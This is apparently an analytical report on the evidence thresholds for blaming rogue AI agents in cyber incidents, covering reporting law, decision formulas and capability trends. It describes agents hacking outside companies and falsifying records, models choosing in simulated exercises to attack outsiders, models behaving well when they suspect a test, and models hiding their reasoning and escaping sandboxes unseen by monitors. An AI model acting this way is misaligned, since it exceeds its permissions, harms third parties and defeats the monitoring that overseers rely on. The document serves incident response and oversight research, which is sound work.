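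The players therefore looked for no-regret responses, meaning measures worth taking whichever explanation is true. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In the formula, F is zero or negative for a no-regret response, so the threshold is zero and the attribution doesn't matter.

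An invented example shows why such measures can be the best choice even when one suspect is more likely than the others. Suppose the officials think China is 50 per cent likely to be responsible, terrorists 20 per cent and a rogue AI 30 per cent. The costs below are in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost if China | Cost if terrorists | Cost if rogue AI | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 10 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
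| Work with China to lock down networks | 60 | 20 | 10 | 37 |
| Strengthen defences and keep investigating | 30 | 25 | 30 | 29 |

Strengthening defences has the lowest expected cost because it is never disastrous, even though it is not the best response to any of the three suspects. Confronting the most likely culprit has the highest expected cost.

The players also wanted ways to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, and doubted that the government could do either. Preparing targeted shutdowns lowers the evidence threshold, because a switch that disables one model of delivery robot has a much smaller F than an order that stops every robot in the country. Officials could therefore use it on much weaker suspicion. Fear of further attacks also lowered the threshold, by raising the expected harm from holding back. Smith and colleagues found that this fear pushed players towards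 more aggressive action.

Four runs of one scenario can't establish how real officials would behave. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts who had never been officials, and the researchers adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. The scenario's writers had also decided in advance that the culprit was an AI. But the exercise's most useful finding is the conflict between the responses, which doesn't depend on who was playing.

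### From saving logs to striking back

The freight company's options, with one that only a government has, can be put in order of the evidence they require:

| Response | F | M | Threshold | Worth doing at 35%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and the agent's current state | 0 or less | Any | 0% | Yes |
| Change passwords and warn the supplier | 0 or less | Any | 0% | Yes |
| Isolate the server for a day | 1 | 50 | 2% | Yes |
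| Ask the agent's developer to search its records | 1 | 19 | 5% | Yes |
| Suspend the agent for three weeks and keep investigating | 31 | 80 | 28% | Yes, narrowly |
| Blame the agent and stop investigating | 108 | 80 | 57% | No |
| Accuse the agent publicly | 20 | 5 | 80% | No |
| Retaliate against the agent's owner (governments only) | 99 | 1 | 99% | No |

How much evidence a response requires depends more on whether the company can undo it and whether it leaves other explanations open than on how dramatic it is. Blaming the agent internally attracts no attention, but it requires twice as much evidence as suspending the agent while the investigation continues.

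M also depends on what else the company could do. It would be much larger for a public accusation if the company had no other way to alert the developer, whose other customers may be running the same agent. Privately asking the developer to search its records provides most of the same warning at a small fraction of the risk. The company can also publish what it knows without accusing anyone, by saying that customer data left the server, that a human intruder is the leading explanation and that it has not ruled out the agent. In many places, data protection law would require it to tell the affected customers about the leak, whoever sent the data.

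### Thresholds in existing rules

Official rules seldom work like this. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. Some rules and proposals have appeared since, but most specify how serious an incident must be and give little guidance on how sure anyone must be that an AI caused it.

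The Institute for Security and Technology proposes six warning levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1, warning signs such as deception or unauthorised acquisition of resources appear only in research settings. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed systems, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across several deployed systems. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has fundamentally failed. The institute does not say which level currently applies, and it leaves specific countermeasures to later publications.

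These levels describe the general state of AI, so they are more useful for setting a prior than for judging one incident. They also depend on earlier attributions being right, because a rogue AI incident mistaken for an ordinary break-in never raises the level. The Hugging Face attack would be hard to assign to one level. The agents were being tested, which suggests Level 1, but they did measurable harm to an outside company and falsified records, which suggests Level 4.

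Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a more specific procedure. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. The first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor, stated with a level of confidence. Later criteria include severity, spread across borders and near misses. Some events, including a developer's loss of control over a model, trigger immediate escalation even without confirmed harm. They based this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

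The procedure escalated the 2025 espionage campaign and classed the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh as an alert, a lower status. It discarded an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, in which AI's involvement was unconfirmed. This shows the risk of asking about causation first. By the threshold formula, a possible mass poisoning deserves attention at a much lower probability of AI involvement than a hostile blog post does, so the first filter should require less evidence as the potential harm grows. The sample is only ten cases, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently.

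They also criticise existing law for mostly requiring confirmed harm before anyone has to report. California's law is a good example. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes developers of the most computationally expensive models report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

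- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

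Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt. California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), but its attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

This threshold looks too high for what the law asks of developers. A report under SB 53 is exempt from public records requests, and the developer can amend it later, so a mistaken report does little damage. A missed one could leave the state unaware of a growing danger. Because F is so much smaller than M, developers should have to report on a modest suspicion. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma that the law is meant to ease, which is that early regulation may entrench bad policies while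 late regulation may leave people exposed. Incident reports are one of the easiest ways to get evidence that would help, but the state will receive few of them if the law requires them only after deaths.

The 15-day reporting period also starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that mistakes its own agent for an intruder has arguably not discovered the incident yet, so the mistake delays the report as well as the repair.

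OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under that wording, the law could apply before any harm occurred. But the restriction to third parties would apparently leave out events like the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software store in June, which came before the attack on Hugging Face. A state report in November went further, recommending wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Neither recommendation is law yet.

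The European Union's AI Act comes closer to setting an evidence threshold. As adopted, Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link with their system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and within 15 days in any case. This allows a report before the cause is certain. But the Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, and its rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for many uses, such as credit assessment and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices.

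The Act's separate duties for the largest general-purpose models, including reporting, kept their original timetable. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the EU's AI Office will supervise systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and will receive serious incident reports about them. The scope of the reporting duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package service, and suggests that this legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

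Deadlines vary as well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act with the severity-based deadlines in California and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A short deadline works best when the law accepts a provisional answer. Seventy-two hours is long enough to report that an agent might be responsible, but Hugging Face would have needed more time to find out whose agents had attacked it.

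### If the possible loss is catastrophic

The formula seems to fail when M is enormous. If missing a rogue AI could lead to human extinction, F/(F + M) is practically zero for any F, and the faintest suspicion would justify shutting down anything. Philosophers call arguments like this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets a victim to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward that the victim can't quite rule out.

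M includes only the loss that the response would prevent. Suppose that a takeover by AI would cost $100 trillion, that a rogue agent at a freight company has a one-in-a-million chance of starting one, and that isolating the server would stop it one time in a hundred. Isolation then prevents an expected $1 million of catastrophic loss, or 200 units, which raises M from 50 to 250. The threshold falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, below the prior of 0.5 per cent, so the engineer should isolate the server on the alert alone.

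For minor, reversible measures, the objection is largely right, and the possibility of catastrophe is a good reason to take them early. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. A 5 per cent threshold implies that M is only 19 times F, so the institute could have named a much lower figure for such a modest step.

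The argument is much weaker for public accusations, because an accusation would do little more to stop a takeover than a private warning to the developer. It also fails for the most drastic responses, because they carry catastrophic risks of their own. If the United States confronted China over an attack by a rogue AI, it might start a war and would lose the help it needed most. When both F and M are enormous, their ratio matters again, so the officials again need evidence.

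Nobody can reliably estimate a one-in-a-million chance, either. If the figure were one in 100 million, the threshold for isolating the server would return to about 2 per cent. An engineer who wants to allow for catastrophe without trusting such numbers can ask how many false alarms the company could tolerate. Isolating every server on the first alert would mean 995 needless isolations in the security firm's 1,000 cases, at a cost of about $5 million, and staff might well be ignoring the order by the hundredth. Anyone who wanted a hospital's or a rival's systems offline could also exploit a very low threshold, because they would only have to plant a faint sign of rogue AI for the defenders to isolate the systems themselves.

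## How the thresholds should move as AI becomes more capable

The freight company's estimates will go out of date as AI agents improve, because four quantities in the engineer's calculation will change. The prior rises because companies run more agents and each agent can do more. The likelihood ratios shift because capable agents may leave fewer traces, while people with AI tools leave traces that look like an agent's. Missing a rogue agent does more harm, and so does wrongly blaming an agent once a company depends on it. These changes partly offset one another, so the engineer has to work through each before deciding to act on less evidence.

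### Zero Energy

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute has since built harder simulations. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

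| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The simulation had taken five months to design, build and secure. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on a separate outside test, in which GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not break into fully hardened targets. Zero Energy is therefore a better guide to what could happen at a laboratory that tests models without safeguards than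 to what a customer's agent could do at a freight company.

### Able to do it, and inclined to

An investigator can exclude any suspect that could not have carried out the attack. Until recently, if an intruder had crossed a well-defended network by a route nobody knew about, that was a good reason to exclude an AI agent working alone. Agents can no longer be excluded on that basis, but this is not evidence that one was responsible, because a rogue agent must also attempt the attack without anyone telling it to.

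GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, the hardest test, yet it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that Astra, the more capable model, did not. A real company's defences can be much weaker than those in the test, so a model that fails the test may still cause an incident if it is inclined to try.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured inclination separately. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

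| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
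| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The rate rose with capability among the OpenAI models but fell sharply among Anthropic's after Mythos 5, so an investigator could not have predicted a model's rate from its capability alone.

The last column matters for forecasting. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles. Greater ability removes such obstacles, so a successor with the same inclinations might attack often. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged the attack to be off limits, and a more capable successor could still hold back for that reason.

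Neither the high rates nor the low ones apply directly to real work. Anthropic's later models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently if it believed they were real.

### When the old count is out of date

A base rate taken from past cases is an average over the period in which they happened. If the rate is rising, the average is too low for today and lower still for next year. With steady exponential growth, the size of the error is

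current rate / average rate = gT / (1 − e^(−gT))

where T is the length of the record and g is 0.693 divided by the time the rate takes to double. Suppose rogue AI incidents double every four months and the security firm's record covers the past year. The current rate is then 2.4 times the recorded average. Over the next year the firm should expect eight times as many cases as last year, or 40 instead of 5.

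A shorter record would be more current but might contain only one or two cases. The engineer can do better by updating the parts of the exposure formula, since the company can count agent runs every week and test its containment against each new model. Suppose the security firm's clients now make 30 million agent runs instead of 10 million, and containment fails one time in 6 instead of one time in 20. If agents still do something unauthorised in 1 run in 100,000, unauthorised acts rise from 100 to 300 and escapes from 5 to 50. Rogue AI incidents are then ten times as common, even though agents are no more inclined to misbehave.

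If the firm still sees 900 faults and 95 human intruders but now has 50 rogue agents, the prior for rogue AI is 50 in 1,045, or 4.8 per cent. Of the 50 agents, 13.5 would produce both of the engineer's clues, the timing match and the stolen logins, compared with about 2.4 of the intruders and 0.09 of the faults. Together, the clues now give an 85 per cent probability of rogue AI, up from 35 per cent.

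The company's costs have not changed, so neither have its thresholds. What has changed is the strength of the evidence needed to reach them:

| Response | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed with 5 AI cases | With 50 AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server for a day | 2% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Suspend the agent for three weeks | 28% | 77 | 8 |
| Blame the agent and stop investigating | 57% | 269 | 27 |
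| Accuse the agent publicly | 80% | 796 | 80 |

The timing match has a likelihood ratio of about 9, so it now justifies a three-week suspension by itself. The two clues together have a ratio of 109, which is enough even for a public accusation. The company should still wait before making one, for the same reason as the staff at the training cluster. The increase from 35 to 85 per cent came entirely from what other companies' agents had done, and rerunning the company's own agent on a copy of the server would provide evidence about that agent.

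The assumption that the other counts stay fixed is also doubtful, because criminals can use the same capable models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from early 2025 in which one person with limited technical skill used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. If human intruders also became ten times as common, the engineer's two clues would imply a 36 per cent probability of rogue AI, almost exactly the original figure. A company that reads about Zero Energy and raises its estimate only for rogue agents will blame AI too often.

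### Clues that lose their value

Suppose agents become better at concealment, for instance by working through processes that their own logs don't record, and the probability of a timing match when an agent is responsible falls from 0.9 to 0.3. With 50 AI cases, the probability that an agent was responsible, given both clues, is then 65 per cent instead of 85.

Concealment misleads investigators more when a clue is missing than when it is found. Suppose the engineer finds the stolen logins but no timing match. The probability of rogue AI is 3 per cent if agents nearly always leave a match, but 19 per cent if they leave one only three times in ten. As agents get better at concealment, investigators who still treat a missing match as proof of innocence will miss more cases.

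The evidence that agents are getting harder to monitor is recent. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) examined how monitorability could decline, including for investigations after an incident. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

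*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, describes the main experiments. One measured how much a model can work out on mathematics problems without writing down its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

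In another experiment, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try to leave the weakest sandbox, it escaped without triggering an alert 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

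These experiments show what models can do when instructed, but don't establish how often they hide anything unprompted. Capabilities also don't all improve together. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at simulated network attacks, by 100 per cent to 94, and at finding and exploiting flaws, by 100 to 85, but the two were practically equal at evading detection, at 52 and 51 per cent. The engineer in the freight example should therefore plan for a possible fall from 0.9 to 0.3, but shouldn't assume it merely because a new model is better at breaking in.

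Losing agents' written reasoning would hamper investigators more in explaining why an incident happened than in identifying who or what carried it out. A firewall record can show that an agent sent the data even if the agent wrote nothing about it. Investigators rely much more on what the agent wrote to find out whether it misread its task or followed instructions in a planted document.

Other clues weaken because human intruders have begun to resemble AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, interviewed three experts. All three thought the best way to distinguish an autonomous AI from human-directed misuse was to examine what the attacker produces. One expected an AI to be far too thorough, disguising an entire codebase where a person would disguise a single function. He also expected a rogue AI to have the skill of a state's hackers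 but trivial aims.

Thoroughness and great skill in a petty crime suggest a rogue AI only when human intruders work by hand. A person who directs an agent gets its thoroughness too, and the skill stops being unusual once it is widely available. If half of rogue agents but only 1 in 100 human intruders showed great skill in a petty crime, the likelihood ratio would be 50. If such skill could be rented for a few hundred dollars and 1 in 4 human intruders showed it in petty crimes, the ratio would fall to 2.

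Greater capability also makes some unrequested actions stronger evidence of rogue AI. An agent that deletes files without being asked may have misunderstood its instructions. But *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for signs of scheming in public reports, points out that incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models get better at complex tasks. Its automated classifier defaults to ordinary error in uncertain cases, which is reasonable for error-prone models but will need review as they improve.

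### Higher costs on both sides

A more capable agent can do more harm before anyone stops it. Suppose a new agent could do ten times as much damage in a day, so that the cost of failing to isolate the server, M, rises from 50 units to 500. The threshold for isolation then falls from 2 per cent to 1/501, or 0.2 per cent. This is below the original prior of 0.5 per cent, so every alert triggers isolation before the engineer has examined any evidence.

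But the cost of acting wrongly, F, may rise too. If the company has let its clerks go and the agent now assigns lorries as well as checking manifests, a day without it might cost 10 units instead of 1. With M at 500, the threshold returns to about 2 per cent, although either mistake would cost ten times as much as before.

The threshold for a public accusation could rise even as the threshold for disconnecting an agent falls. If half the freight industry runs on the same model, a false accusation might interrupt deliveries across the country and do 200 units of harm instead of 20. A private warning to the developer would still achieve most of what a true accusation would, so M stays at 5. The threshold for accusing therefore rises from 80 to 98 per cent, and the engineer's 85 per cent is no longer enough.

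### When every alert crosses the threshold

With M at 500 and F still at 1, isolating a server after each of the 1,045 alerts would prevent up to 25,000 units of damage and cause 995 units through needless isolations. But if so many false alarms led staff to ignore half the orders, the company would lose 12,500 units of protection, far more than the 995 units lost to needless isolations.

Total losses would rise if the company automatically compared each alert with the agent's log and isolated the server only when the times matched. Isolations would fall from 1,045 to 140, about a third of them justified, which would avoid about 900 units of loss from needless isolations. However, the check would miss 5 of the 50 rogue agents, for a loss of 2,500 units. An alert without a match still has a 0.55 per cent probability of rogue AI, above the 0.2 per cent threshold. To justify leaving a server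 connected, a clean result needs a likelihood ratio below about 1/25. Few single checks are that good, but two independent checks as good as the timing match would be enough, with a combined ratio of about 1/80.

The company can also make a very low threshold more practical by using a smaller first response that is automatic and temporary. Instead of cutting off the server for a day, it could block transfers to unfamiliar addresses for an hour while the two checks run. If each block costs $100, blocking after all 995 ordinary alerts would cost about $100,000, compared with about $5 million for isolating the server each time. Staff would isolate the server only if at least one check failed to clear the alert. There would be about 230 isolations, roughly one in five of them for a real agent, and about one agent in a hundred would get through.

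The two-stage transcript search in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) worked the same way. In both cases, the first stage should err towards flagging too much, because anything it discards never reaches the second.

If agents get better at concealing themselves, the timing check will miss more of them and the company will have to replace the check. An internet provider's traffic record would be a good substitute.

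### Revising the figures before a crisis

Someone has to notice that an estimate is out of date, preferably before an incident in which one answer would be more convenient than another. The freight company could decide in advance which events require a review:

| Event | What to review first |
|---|---|
| A model passes a test that earlier models failed, or its developer gives it a higher risk rating | Chance that containment fails; cost of a miss |
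| The company changes its agent's model or permissions | All four quantities |
| Researchers show that agents can evade a kind of log or monitor | Likelihood ratios for clues from that source |
| An investigator overturns an earlier attribution | The prior, and other cases closed on similar grounds |
| The company stops being able to do the agent's work by hand | Cost of a false attribution |
| Three months pass without any of these | All four quantities |

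Developers' risk ratings make good triggers because they have published definitions. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating when launching it in November. UK AISI's results support that rating, and Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

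A trigger should start a review, but some figures may not need to change. If the manifest agent still runs on an older model, Zero Energy is irrelevant to what that agent can do. It matters only for the chance that a stranger's agent, or a stranger using one, got in.

Jackson and colleagues criticise developers' existing risk thresholds for treating capability as strictly yes or no. They propose Bayesian networks, which link probabilities so that new evidence about one quantity updates all those connected to it. They warn that such a network's structure needs regular review as well as its numbers, so the engineer should check whether the list of five explanations is still complete. They also warn against comparing each new AI model only with the last, because a series of small increases can make an intolerable risk seem normal. The company should therefore keep its first set of figures and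 compare every revision with those too.

A small group should choose the prior, rather than the engineer on duty during an incident. The group should include both the manager who would bear the losses from a needless shutdown and the one who would be held responsible for a leak. It should write down the figures, the date and the reasons, and the engineer should use those figures unless there is a recorded reason not to. The agent's developer and the security firm can supply data but shouldn't make the decision. Jackson and colleagues note that industry reports may exaggerate particular threats to increase demand, and they recommend combining several kinds of source. A public agency that pooled incident counts from many companies could give small firms a more neutral starting point.

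Before adopting the figures, the group can test them on past cases. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests a set of international criteria this way. It changes details of known incidents, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data was available, to find where the classification would change. The company should learn before an incident whether a small change in the prior would turn a one-hour block into a three-week suspension.

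After an incident, the company can score its estimate. The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, is the average of

(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if rogue AI was responsible and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. The engineer's original 35 per cent would score 0.42 if the agent proved responsible and 0.12 if it didn't. The average can flatter a useless investigator, however. Someone who wrote 0.5 per cent on all of the security firm's first 1,000 alerts would score about 0.005, which looks superb, without identifying any of the five agents. The company should use that score as the one to beat, and count missed and false attributions separately because they cost different amounts.

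Missed attributions are much harder to count, since investigators rarely reopen a case that looks settled. UK AISI faced a similar problem when it built a monitor to detect models cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. It still treats the monitor's counts as minimums. A company can test its investigators in a similar way by having a tester stage rogue-agent incidents on an isolated network and mixing the records into the investigators' caseload. If they attribute two of ten staged cases to a human intruder, the company has some idea of what share of real cases they miss.

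### The case against acting on less evidence

Some people would keep the evidence requirements where they are, or raise them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, argues that it is unhelpful to say the models in the July 2026 incidents had "gone rogue", because this shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards or failed to isolate the test environment. On this view, the models were following instructions to find complicated paths through a computer system. Much of the near-term risk is then a matter of containment, which any organisation can practise without owning an advanced model. If investigators need less evidence to blame an AI, careless people will find it easier to escape blame.

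The paper is right about containment, and its argument favours low thresholds for measures such as blocking a transfer or isolating a server, which accuse nobody. Public accusations and investigations that stop too soon risk excusing careless people, so the threshold for making an accusation or closing an investigation can stay high or rise.

The claim that the models merely followed instructions is weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models the same kind of exercise, and the share of runs in which a model tried to attack outsiders ranged from none to 60 per cent. If the instructions explained everything, the models would not have differed so much. Whether a model recognised the test may explain some of the difference, but an investigation that looked only at the humans' mistakes would miss the rest.

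A more technical objection is that a rising prior can push itself higher. Suppose the security firm records a case as rogue AI whenever the probability is above 50 per cent. Of 100 cases at 85 per cent, about 15 have ordinary causes, but the firm counts all 100 when it calculates next year's prior. The higher prior then pushes more doubtful cases above 50 per cent, so the count rises again even if agents behave exactly as before.

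The firm can stop this growth by recording probabilities instead of verdicts, so that a case at 85 per cent adds 0.85 to the count for rogue AI and 0.15 to the counts for other causes. This won't correct a wrong prior, because each recorded probability depends on it. To correct the prior, the firm needs some cases whose cause can be established without it, such as those where a developer's session records show the agent sending the data and no instruction to do so.
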